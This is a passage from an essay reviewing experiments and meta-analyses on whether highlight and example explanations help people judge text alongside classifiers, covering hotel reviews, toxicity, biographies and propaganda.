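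Lai and colleagues did not measure how often a count of LIME's colours matches BERT's prediction, which would help to choose between these possibilities.

### What the choice of words reveals

Colour can disclose a prediction. The choice of which words to mark can too, if the reader knows how the algorithm chooses. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* with a mathematical model in which an algorithm sees every feature of a case but reveals only a few, and a person has to infer the rest.

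Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader. A naive reader learns only from the revealed values. A sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm revealed those features and not others. If I is the set of revealed features, x_I their values, and σ the rule that picks the set for each case x, the two readers believe

naive: P(x | x_I)

sophisticated: P(x | x_I and σ(x) = I).

In one of their examples, a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, and the second is 0 or an odd number such as 9. All four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm reveals one feature, the first if the sum of the two is odd and the second if it is even.

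| True values | Algorithm reveals | Sophisticated reader infers | Naive reader guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | second = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | first = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 4.5 |
| 0 and 9 | first = 0 | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4.5 |
| 1 and 9 | second = 9 | 1 and 9 | 0.5 and 9 |

The sophisticated reader always recovers both values. For instance, when the algorithm reveals that the first feature is 1, this reader knows the sum must be odd, so the second feature must be 0. The naive reader guesses the average for the missing feature and has a mean squared error of 10.25. If the algorithm had always revealed the second feature, the naive reader's error would have been only 0.25. Replacing 9 with a larger number widens the gap without limit, so highlighting that is perfect for one reader can be very bad for another.

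Conversely, a rule that is best for naive readers can be far from the best for sophisticated ones. Guo and Spiess still recommend designing for naive readers, because finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large problems, and the resulting rules tend to be complicated and unintuitive.

They also simulated a naive reader who estimates the price and other features of 1,521 homes. Relative to an error of 1 with nothing revealed, the error was 0.39 when the algorithm revealed the same ten features for every home and 0.16 when it chose ten separately for each home. Revealing all 43 available features gave an error of 0.24, so more information sometimes made the reader's estimates worse.

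This work involved no human participants and no text. In its model, the reader also sees only what the algorithm reveals, whereas someone judging a hotel review can read all of it. Still, the distinction helps explain the results for unsigned highlights. A sophisticated reader would know that the marked words have the largest weights in either direction, recall the direction of each, and work out the likely prediction. Participants in the second experiment gained nothing from unsigned highlights even after a tutorial, so few of them can have done this successfully. Signed highlights remove the need to remember each word's direction.

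Some highlighting methods give away the label just by which words they select. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a digit-recognition system that learned to encode its prediction in its choice of features, instead of selecting the most important ones. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that an explanation computed for the predicted label can leave out evidence against that label and make it look more likely than it is. Lai and colleagues avoided this second problem by marking words for both labels. If a designer marked only the words that support the prediction, a reader who knew which label each word supports could infer the predicted label even if all the highlights were the same colour.

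### Do highlights teach people how the classifier works?

If signed highlights improve people's reading, some of the benefit should remain after the highlights are removed. The first experiment is consistent with this. People who had studied coloured reviews later scored three to six points higher on plain ones than people with no tutorial, though the difference was significant only for the group given random reviews. Two other studies also removed the highlights before testing, but they tested people on the classifier's behaviour and didn't measure how accurately people classified text themselves.

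Hase and Bansal did not show LIME's explanations with the texts in their forward simulation test because the explanations would have revealed the classifier's output. LIME's gain was about one point for text, which was far from significant (p = 0.83), and 11 points for tables of personal data that the classifier used to predict income (p = 0.014). Lessons from text may be harder to reuse because the important words change from one film review to the next, while a table has the same columns for every person. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they learned from the 16 practice cases.

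In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to make learning easier. They used the hotel reviews again, with 173 participants who each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's prediction and then edited the text to make the classifier less confident in it. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change the writer's opinion of the hotel. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed. Highlights appeared only during training, after participants had guessed.

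No explanation significantly improved people's guesses about what a classifier would predict. For a linear classifier, people guessed 53.1% of predictions correctly without highlights and 54.5% with them. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants could try out changes and see the effect immediately, and because people usually regard linear classifiers as easy to interpret.

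Editing gave a more positive result, though the evidence is borderline. On test reviews, people who had trained with the linear classifier's weights reduced its confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for people who had trained without highlights. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant at the 0.05 level, but their 95% interval for it runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero.

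They also tested explanations of BERT. People did not edit better after training with LIME or integrated gradients, which scores words by how BERT's output changes as the text gradually replaces a blank input. People reduced BERT's confidence by 6.1 points after LIME, 10.4 after integrated gradients, and 9.2 with no explanation.

Explanations based on a simpler substitute for BERT worked better. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 further reviews, and it matched BERT 88.2% of the time. They highlighted words by this classifier's weights and also listed its 20 strongest words for each label. People who saw both the highlights and the list reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and reversed its prediction on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. People who saw only the highlights reduced BERT's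 confidence by 14.9 points, which was not clearly better than having no explanation.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people may pick up a few associations without understanding how they combine, which could explain the difference between guessing and editing. Someone who knows that "my" counts towards "deceptive" can edit a review by removing that word, but to guess the prediction they have to weigh all the words against each other. With signed highlights on the review itself, readers have much less weighing to do, which may be why accuracy in Lai and colleagues' experiments was so much higher while the colours were visible.

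### Knowing why a word matters

Participants in both the interviews and the online experiments asked why the marked words were deceptive or genuine. Readers can count colours if they know which class each colour indicates, but knowing the reason might help them recognise when a pattern doesn't apply. Lai and colleagues give the example of a New York hotel review that mentions Chicago. If the word is part of a specific comparison, a reader who treats it as a sign of deception would be misled.

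In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked four language models to suggest why 30 words consistently predicted whether the Chicago reviews were genuine or deceptive. They combined the answers into nine patterns, including that genuine reviews often mention local landmarks and that deceptive reviews often use prominent place or brand names. A plausible reason can still be wrong, and researchers have offered different reasons why "Chicago" predicts a deceptive review. Qu and colleagues suggest that people who write fake reviews repeat a hotel's full name, including the city, to reinforce the brand, whereas Lai and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a stay name the city because they have nothing more specific to mention.

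To check that the patterns were real, Qu and colleagues gave them to the same language models and asked the models to classify the reviews. Each model's accuracy rose by two to five points. The researchers also trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used the nine patterns did better on these reviews than one that used individual words. In a separate evaluation, the patterns improved people's understanding of the cues, which is a different outcome from accuracy.

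## Why do highlights often add little once the prediction is shown?

Highlights can make people who already see the classifier's label more accurate in two ways. People may follow the label more often, which helps if the classifier is more accurate than they are, or they may get better at telling right labels from wrong ones. In the hotel-review experiment, nearly all of the gain came from people following the label more often. In experiments where doing so could improve accuracy only a little, highlights did not make people significantly more accurate, though they sometimes saved time.

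### How much is following the classifier worth?

The accuracy formula for the hotel reviews works for any task with two labels. If a is the share of texts that the classifier gets right, and r and w are again reliance when it is right and when it is wrong, then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

Now suppose an explanation raises both r and w by d, so that people follow the classifier more often but no more selectively. They gain a × d on the texts it gets right and lose (1 − a) × d on the others, so accuracy changes by

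a × d − (1 − a) × d = d × (2a − 1).

Lai and Tan's classifier was right on 87% of reviews, and people who saw its label with the heatmap followed it 78.7% of the time. If they had followed right and wrong labels equally often, their accuracy would have been

0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 ≈ 0.712,

or 71.2%, compared with the 72.5% that Lai and Tan observed. The formula does even better at predicting the gain. Reliance was 14.3 points higher with the heatmap than with the label alone, which should add 14.3 × 0.74 = 10.6 points of accuracy, and the actual gain was also 10.6. For examples the formula predicts 7.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.8.

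Any message that persuaded people to follow the predicted label equally often would therefore have raised accuracy just as much, even if it contained no information about the review.

The formula can also be split into two parts. If R is overall reliance, then

accuracy = [a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − R)] + 2a(1 − a) × (r − w).

The part in square brackets depends on how often people follow the classifier, and the rest depends on how selectively they follow it. With the heatmap, r was 5.3 points higher than w, which added only about 1.2 points of accuracy.

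The table shows what the same 14.3-point rise in reliance would do with less accurate classifiers.

| Classifier's accuracy | 2a − 1 | Change in human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.74 | +10.6 points |
| 62.5% | 0.25 | +3.6 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5% | −0.25 | −3.6 points |

An experiment the size of Lai and Tan's would detect a 3.6-point gain only about half the time. If a classifier is right half the time, people who follow it indiscriminately will average 50% accuracy, however often they follow it. People can beat chance only by following it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so such a classifier gives a much cleaner test of whether highlights improve judgment.

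### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, argue that explanations are useful only if they help people overturn a model's mistakes more often than they lead people to disregard its correct predictions. They therefore designed an experiment in which people could not do well just by trusting the model.

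Participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and estimated how many people would call each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. To establish the correct answers, Carton and colleagues had already asked 54 other people about each comment. The main experiment had 480 participants from Mechanical Turk, 80 in each of six groups, who each judged 48 comments.

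The model, a neural network, was right on 86% of ordinary comments. But Carton and colleagues deliberately included many that it misclassified, so it was right on only 37.5% of the final set. They also warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable". Red highlights marked the words and phrases that the model identified as toxic.

| Help | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
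|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 9.95 |

Adding highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points (p = 0.96). Two other kinds of highlighting did no better, with accuracy of 52.6% when only the most toxic passage was highlighted and 51.8% when the highlights came from a simple list of toxic words. Carton and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

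The two-label formula needs a change here, because someone who rejects a wrong prediction still has three answers to choose from. If they then pick the right one a share c of the time, raising both reliance rates by d changes accuracy by

d × (a − (1 − a) × c).

With a = 0.375, following the model more often lowers accuracy if c is above 0.6. Showing the prediction raised people's agreement with the model by about 10 points, while their accuracy fell by 1.9 points, a change that was not statistically significant. People became more accurate on comments the model got right and less accurate on those it got wrong.

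Highlights did not change how often people agreed with the prediction, so the formula alone can't explain why they failed to help. It shows only that persuading people to agree more often would not have helped much either. Carton and colleagues suggest that the hard part of this task is predicting how other people will react to a phrase, not finding the phrase. A reader can't tell from a highlighted insult whether 40% or 60% of people would object to it.

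Highlights did change the kind of mistakes people made. Without help, people rated comments as less toxic than the consensus 27.6% of the time and as more toxic 17.9% of the time. With highlights alone, the figures were 35.3% and 13.3%, and both changes were significant. Carton and colleagues think that readers concentrated on the marked words and overlooked evidence elsewhere. The model also highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless, and people questioned this lack of evidence less than they questioned highlighted words.

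The clear benefit of adding highlights to the prediction was speed, with people taking 16% less time per comment (p = 0.03). Seeing a prediction without highlights had slowed them down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed this delay.

### Sentiment and law-school questions

The toxicity model was unusually bad, so highlights might work better with a classifier about as accurate as its readers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, including both hotel-review studies, the classifier alone was more accurate than people who had its help.

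The study had three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were favourable, doing the same for book reviews, and answering four-option questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The classifier was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people from Mechanical Turk, who learned after every answer whether they were right. For reviews, they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the classifier.

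The comparison group saw the predicted answer and the classifier's confidence in it, such as 62.7%. This baseline is harder to beat than the label alone, because confidence helps people decide when to doubt the classifier. The other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME selected words to highlight, either for the predicted label only or for both labels in different colours. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments, so the LSAT results are not evidence about highlights.

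The human accuracy figures below are approximate and come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

| Help | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, with the predicted answer explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
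| The same, with the top two answers explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Classifier alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |

People who saw the prediction and confidence reached complementary performance, meaning they did better than either the classifier or people without help. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain in any task. In the beer experiment, the 95% interval for the effect of highlighting words for the predicted label runs from about −2.5 to +0.6 points, which rules out an effect close to the 10.6 points that the heatmap added in the hotel experiment.

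One reason is that people already followed correct predictions so often that highlights could not increase this much. With a classifier that is right on 84% of reviews, following correct predictions one percentage point more often raises accuracy by 0.84 points. Following wrong predictions about five points more often cancels that gain. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net effect.

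Another reason is that confidence already showed people where the mistakes were likely to be. Bansal and colleagues divided each set of reviews at the classifier's median confidence. It was right on 24 of the 25 more confident predictions and 18 of the 25 less confident ones, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the second half. Imagine a reader who is right on 82% of beer reviews alone, copies the confident predictions and judges the other reviews without help. If the less confident half is no harder for her than the rest, her accuracy will be

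0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.89,

the same as that of the group that saw predictions and confidence. She doesn't need highlights to do this.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce overreliance with "adaptive" highlights, which marked only words supporting the predicted label when confidence was high, but also marked words supporting the other label when it was low. People agreed with uncertain predictions less often than when they saw only words supporting the predicted label, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The classifier was still right on 72% of the less confident predictions. By the formula, following those predictions 10 percentage points less often, without getting better at spotting the wrong ones, lowers accuracy on them by 4.4 points.

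Better-chosen words made no significant difference to accuracy either. For one group, a researcher replaced LIME's highlights with a short, convincing phrase for each label. Accuracy on beer reviews was 89.5% with these phrases and 88% with LIME's adaptive highlights (p = 0.19), and on book reviews it was slightly higher with LIME's. But on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the classifier's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence.

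### Highlights without the prediction

Highlights look more useful when people can't see the prediction. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) tested highlighting three words in each text while hiding the classifier's label. Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted about 6,100 book descriptions into nine categories and judged whether 1,024 film reviews were positive or negative. Nine people judged each text, and each saw, at random, no highlights, highlights from LIME, or highlights from a simpler covariance method that scores words by how strongly their use varies with the classifier's predictions.

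| Highlights | Accuracy on books | Seconds per book | Accuracy on films | Seconds per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 8.67 | 78.0% | 8.91 |
| LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 81.7% | 7.18 |
| Covariance | 65.9% | 8.12 | 84.5% | 6.66 |

The effects on accuracy and speed were significant in both tasks. In a separate check with books, people did slightly worse with random highlights than with none, so it mattered which words were highlighted.

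These gains are relative to having no help, so they don't show what highlights add to a prediction. Much of the benefit may come from the highlights revealing the prediction. The covariance method highlighted only words that supported the classifier's answer, so a reader who sees *hilarious*, *fun* and *warmth* highlighted in a film review can tell that the classifier labeled it positive.

Schmidt and Biessmann also say that explanations more than doubled productivity, which they define as the information people's answers give about the correct labels, in bits per second. For film reviews, it rose from 0.028 to 0.060. People's accuracy rose by 6.5 points and they took a quarter less time over each review, so the doubling does not mean that they judged twice as many reviews.

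Schmidt and Biessmann measured overreliance by dividing the rate of information about the classifier's predictions by the rate of information about the correct labels. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers match the classifier's predictions more closely than the correct labels. For films, the ratio was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with the covariance method. For books, it was just below 1 in all three conditions.

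Their figures for film reviews imply that people gave the classifier's answer on very roughly 74% of reviews without highlights and 88% with highlights from the covariance method. If the classifier was right on 87% of these reviews, as it was on a larger test set, people shared about a third of its mistakes without highlights and about 60% with them. This increase resembles what happens when people see the classifier's label itself.

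### Why highlights cannot expose an error on their own

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a more general reason why explanations rarely help people catch mistakes. They distinguish three things a person might know about a text: its correct label, the classifier's predicted label, and whether the classifier is wrong. If there are only two labels and the prediction is shown, spotting errors is the same problem as classifying the text, because someone who knows that the predicted label is wrong also knows the correct one.

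LIME computes its highlights from the text and the classifier, without using the correct label. Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that the classifier already gives the best prediction it can, so nothing in the classifier could correct that prediction. Highlights can show how the classifier reached its prediction, but any evidence that the prediction is wrong has to come from the reader's own knowledge of the task.

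They call this knowledge "task-specific intuition". In judging sentiment, it includes understanding the language. In diagnosing prostate cancer from a scan, it includes knowing where the prostate is and that dark areas may be tumours. They conclude that explanations cannot lead to complementary performance without assumptions about such intuitions.

Suppose a classifier labels this invented film review positive and highlights *hilarious*: "The trailer was hilarious, but I didn't laugh once during the film." Readers can see that the word describes the trailer and reject the prediction. But if the classifier labels a genuine hotel review deceptive and highlights *my* and *Chicago*, most readers can't tell that it is wrong, because they don't know how often honest guests use these words. Their best option is to accept the label, since the classifier is right 87% of the time.

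This limits how much highlights can help in both kinds of task. Readers of hotel reviews don't know enough to check the highlighted words, while readers of film reviews do, but can usually judge the whole review without highlights. Highlights should therefore help most when readers can recognise a bad reason once they see it but would probably have missed it on their own, perhaps because the text is long.

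One result from Bansal and colleagues fits this account. When the classifier mislabeled a book review, highlighting words for its predicted label made people about 5% more accurate than showing confidence alone, but highlighting made them less accurate on mislabeled beer reviews. Most people could label the mislabeled book reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the classifier less, though they say other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

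The classifier's confidence helps to predict its errors, which is useful to readers who can also judge the text themselves, as they could with beer reviews. But for a reader with no knowledge of the task, the classifier's label is still the best guess as long as the classifier is well calibrated and more than 50% confident.

The argument is about improving on a prediction that people can already see. People who can't see it and start out close to chance can still become more accurate by learning the classifier's patterns, provided they have reason to think the classifier is usually right.

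Intuitions can also be wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated classifier to control which intuitions participants could use. People agreed with predictions more often when they could not use their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched those intuitions. But an explanation that matched a false belief about fake reviews could make a wrong label more convincing. The researchers note that these experiments support their account but do not directly test its main theorems.

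### What pooled analyses add

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments, usually after dividing each difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point in accuracy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from just over 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate, as it was in the hotel-review experiments.

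The same researchers published a similar analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They update the analysis automatically, and used AI agents to find and code 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

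In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the gain from AI help over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments above, because the analysis compares different studies, and those with explanations may also have used better systems or different tasks. The comparison with people working alone also doesn't show how much the explanation adds to the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say it does not establish causes.

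Schemmer and colleagues compared predictions with and without explanations. Across 11 comparisons, explanations added 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Only three comparisons involved text, and all three came from Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment, with effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01.

Schemmer and colleagues also report a much larger effect for text (0.72) than for tables of data (0.01). This gap may not mean that explanations work better on text, because both figures compare people who had a prediction and an explanation with people who had no help. Much of the effect for text could come from the predictions. Three of the 23 text comparisons included neither highlights nor written arguments, because Schemmer and colleagues counted Bansal and colleagues' confidence scores as explanations. The tasks also differed. Six of the eight comparisons for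 tables came from a single paper on predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and its authors thought those tasks might be too complex for the help to make a noticeable difference.

A larger analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found a small benefit. It pooled 68 comparisons of predictions with and without explanations, covering 7,706 participants and several kinds of data. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16), or a little under one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

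Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on its design and reporting, including how it assigned people to groups and whether it left out participants. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significant.

Haag also found no significant difference in performance among feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change for the prediction to change. Because the analysis combined text with other data, it does not show whether examples do worse than highlights on text.

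## Have examples improved accuracy on text in other experiments?

Examples have improved accuracy in some other experiments with text, but not all. People judged biographies more accurately when they saw a prediction with two similar biographies, and retrieved texts helped novices answer trivia questions. Examples of propaganda helped only when the classifier was usually right, and examples of contract claims did not help.

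Of these four experiments, Rong and colleagues cite only the trivia experiment in their survey. The biography experiment appeared in 2023, after the survey. They searched conferences on human-computer interaction and machine learning but none devoted to language processing, where researchers publish many experiments on text.

### Neighbours shown with the classifier's own predictions

Chen and colleagues recruited 26 people and gave 13 of them a text task. They read short online biographies and chose one of five professions for each: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used word counts as input.

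Each participant practised on five biographies with feedback, then judged 16 without help. Next they judged the same 16 in a new order with the classifier's prediction on the screen. Eight of the biographies came with highlights and eight with examples. LIME highlighted words that supported the predicted profession in red and words that supported other professions in blue. The examples were the two training biographies with the most similar word counts, each shown with its true profession and the classifier's prediction for it.

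| Help | Accuracy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 4.4 |
| Prediction and highlights | 64.4% | 4.3 |
| Prediction and examples | 71.2% | 4.6 |
| Classifier alone | 62.5% | – |

With examples, people were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the classifier, a result called complementary performance. They could not have done this by copying the nearest neighbour's true profession, which would have given them about 60% accuracy.

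The gain from examples over no help was significant (p = 0.04) and the gain from highlights was not (p = 0.51). Lai and Tan's experiment had the same pattern with the two explanations swapped. In both cases, this pattern alone doesn't show that one explanation helped more than the other. Here, participants gave 74 correct answers out of 104 with examples and 67 with highlights, and a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.3.

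The other 13 participants used tables of personal data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, and their results were similar. They were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with feature-based explanations and 71.1% with examples. Across both tasks combined, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with examples (p-value about 0.06). Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends more than the p-values.

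### Where did the gain come from?

Chen and colleagues also report how often participants were right before and after they saw the help, separately for cases where the classifier was right and cases where it was wrong. These totals come from their figures for biographies.

| Classifier's prediction | Judgments | Correct before and after highlights | Correct before and after examples |
|---|---|---|---|
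| Right | 65 | 47 → 58 | 41 → 55 |
| Wrong | 39 | 17 → 9 | 20 → 19 |
| All | 104 | 64 → 67 | 61 → 74 |

Compared with working alone, participants shown examples gained 14 correct answers where the classifier was right and lost one where it was wrong, so their improvement came from accepting correct predictions. Showing the predictions alone might have produced the same gain, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants also never judged the biographies a second time without help, so part of the gain could have come from taking a second look.

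Highlights also led people to accept correct predictions, but they reduced the number of correct answers by eight where the classifier was wrong. Examples did better than highlights only on those 39 judgments, where people were right 19 times with examples and 9 times with highlights (p is about 0.02 if the judgments are independent).

This matters because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many mistakes. The classifier was right on 75.4% of biographies in a larger test set, but they chose 10 correct and 6 incorrect predictions for each participant. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the counts above imply

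accuracy with highlights = 0.892 × a + 0.231 × (1 − a)

accuracy with examples = 0.846 × a + 0.487 × (1 − a).

The next table applies these formulas to the classifier's accuracy in the experiment and on the larger test set, and to the accuracy of Lai and Tan's classifier.

| Classifier's accuracy | With highlights | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| 75.4% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
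| 87% | 80.6% | 79.9% |

Rough projections from a few dozen judgments suggest that the advantage of examples shrinks as the classifier improves and disappears when it is about 85% accurate, though people might treat a better classifier differently. Still, readers could behave the same way in both experiments and make examples look better in Chen and colleagues' but highlights look slightly better in Lai and Tan's.

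### How participants came to overrule the classifier

Participants thought aloud while using the explanations, and Chen and colleagues found three reasons why participants rejected predictions. Sometimes they had a strong opinion about the answer before considering the explanation. Sometimes they knew enough about the details of a text to find fault with the explanation. Sometimes they saw signs that the classifier was unreliable on that kind of text.

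Highlights got in the way of forming an opinion because they appeared on the text itself. One participant said the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading. The examples appeared separately, so participants could read the biography first and ignore the examples if they were already sure.

In ten cases, participants had been right on their own but switched to a wrong prediction after seeing highlights. In three of these, they said they had only a weak opinion, and in three they found the highlighted words convincing. In the other four, they disagreed with the highlights, for instance because the words seemed meaningless, but accepted the prediction anyway.

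Participants could also learn something about the text from examples. One participant correctly chose "professor" for a biography the classifier had labelled "teacher", after noticing that it mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did both example biographies, which were of professors. Another switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after learning from an example that an organisation named in both biographies had to do with teaching. Highlights can only draw attention to an organisation's name, so a reader couldn't learn from them what it does.

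Participants had the clearest warning that the classifier might be wrong when it had misclassified both neighbours. This happened in 10 of the 104 judgments, and the classifier was wrong about the biography every time. Participants answered correctly in nine of those ten. They had been right in eight of them without help, so the warning mostly stopped them from abandoning a correct answer. With highlights, people who had been right where the classifier was wrong kept their answer only 7 times out of 17.

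One misclassified neighbour was a much weaker sign than two that the classifier was wrong. The classifier was wrong in 13 of 34 such cases, compared with 16 of 60 when it had classified both neighbours correctly. In the 29 cases where the classifier was wrong but had misclassified at most one neighbour, participants had been right 12 times alone and were right 10 times with examples.

Highlights could also serve as a warning when the words for and against the prediction were nearly balanced. Few participants noticed this, and it was not strongly related to whether their decisions were correct.

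The double warning also requires a classifier that makes mistakes on its own training texts. In this experiment, the classifier misclassified about a quarter of the neighbours that participants saw. Many neural networks fit their training texts almost perfectly, so readers using them would rarely see a misclassified neighbour.

Participants' preferences did not match their results. Across both tasks, 11 people preferred feature-based explanations, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations, 7 were more accurate with examples.

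These participants were also unusual. In the whole group of 26, 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning and another 31% had used it often. Each spent about 45 minutes with a moderator and earned $35. People who have to explain their reasoning to a moderator may study examples more carefully than people who work alone for a few cents per text. But judging the same biographies beforehand may have strengthened their opinions, although many did not notice the repetition.

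### Examples that stand for prototypes

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, tested examples that play a direct part in the prediction. Their classifier decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. Like the prototype classifier in Hase and Bansal's study, it represents each sentence as a list of numbers, x, and it measures the squared distance from x to each of 20 prototypes:

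‖x − pⱼ‖².

The classifier then computes its answer from these 20 distances alone. During training, each prototype moves towards at least one training sentence, and each training sentence moves towards at least one prototype. A prototype is a list of numbers, so people see the training sentence closest to it instead.

Das and colleagues had to stop the prototypes from all settling near the same few sentences. They collected the five training sentences nearest to each prototype, which could have yielded as many as 100 different sentences. At first they found only 17. After they rescaled the distances during training, they found 88, so readers could see more varied examples.

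In one case, the sentence to judge described a "feeding frenzy" over a political scandal, and one of the examples described people who saw an investigation as a "witch hunt". The sentences are about different events, but a reader can learn something about propaganda by noticing that both use an emotionally loaded phrase.

For the user study, Das and colleagues chose 20 sentences. Half contained propaganda, and within each half the classifier was right on five sentences and wrong on five. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and told them that the classifier was wrong half the time. One group saw only the sentence to classify. Other groups also saw five random training sentences, five sentences representing the most influential prototypes, or those same five with the classifier's prediction.

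People were right 59% of the time without help and 44% with random examples, so irrelevant examples seem to have made them less accurate. Das and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 40%, not 50%, because participants could also answer that they had no idea. Random highlights raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's experiment, but people there also saw a predicted label that was usually right. Das and colleagues showed no label with the random examples.

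The effect of the prototype examples depended on how often the classifier was right. When it was always wrong, people who saw only the examples were right 38% of the time, and people who also saw the prediction were right 26% of the time. When the classifier was right half the time, both groups did better than people with random examples but worse than people without help. When it was right 75% of the time, people who saw the examples and the prediction were right 67% of the time. When it was always right, both groups did better than people without help, and those who also saw the prediction were right 84% of the time.

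Das and colleagues did not use four classifiers to get these results. They collected one set of answers and then resampled it to contain different shares of correct predictions. The results for people who saw the prediction therefore follow roughly from two numbers:

accuracy ≈ 0.84 × a + 0.26 × (1 − a).

By this formula, the prediction and examples raise people's accuracy above 59% only if the classifier is right more than about 57% of the time. If it is right 50% of the time, the formula gives 55%. Judging by its published scores, the classifier was right about 79% of the time on ordinary test sentences, so the formula gives 72%. That would be well above what people achieved alone but below the classifier's own accuracy.

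The comparison with 59% is also a little generous, because that figure covers all 20 sentences and people without help may have done better on the ones that the classifier got right. Das and colleagues collected 540 answers in total. Even if they had divided those answers among only these four groups, a difference between two groups would have to reach about 12 points to be significant, and the gain at 75% was 8 points.

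No group in the experiment saw the prediction alone, and none saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether examples add anything to a prediction or whether they work better or worse than highlights. The drop from 38% to 26% when participants also saw a wrong prediction suggests that much of the effect came from the prediction.

The classifier's design may also have made the examples less useful on their own. Das and colleagues used 19 prototypes for propaganda and only one for other sentences, because harmless sentences have little in common except that they lack propaganda. At least four of the five examples must therefore have represented propaganda, even when the sentence being classified was harmless. A reader who did not see the prediction could easily have inferred from them that the sentence was propaganda too.

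### Retrieved texts in a trivia game

Feng and Boyd-Graber studied Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time. The clues start obscure and get easier. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one, so they have to decide when they know enough.

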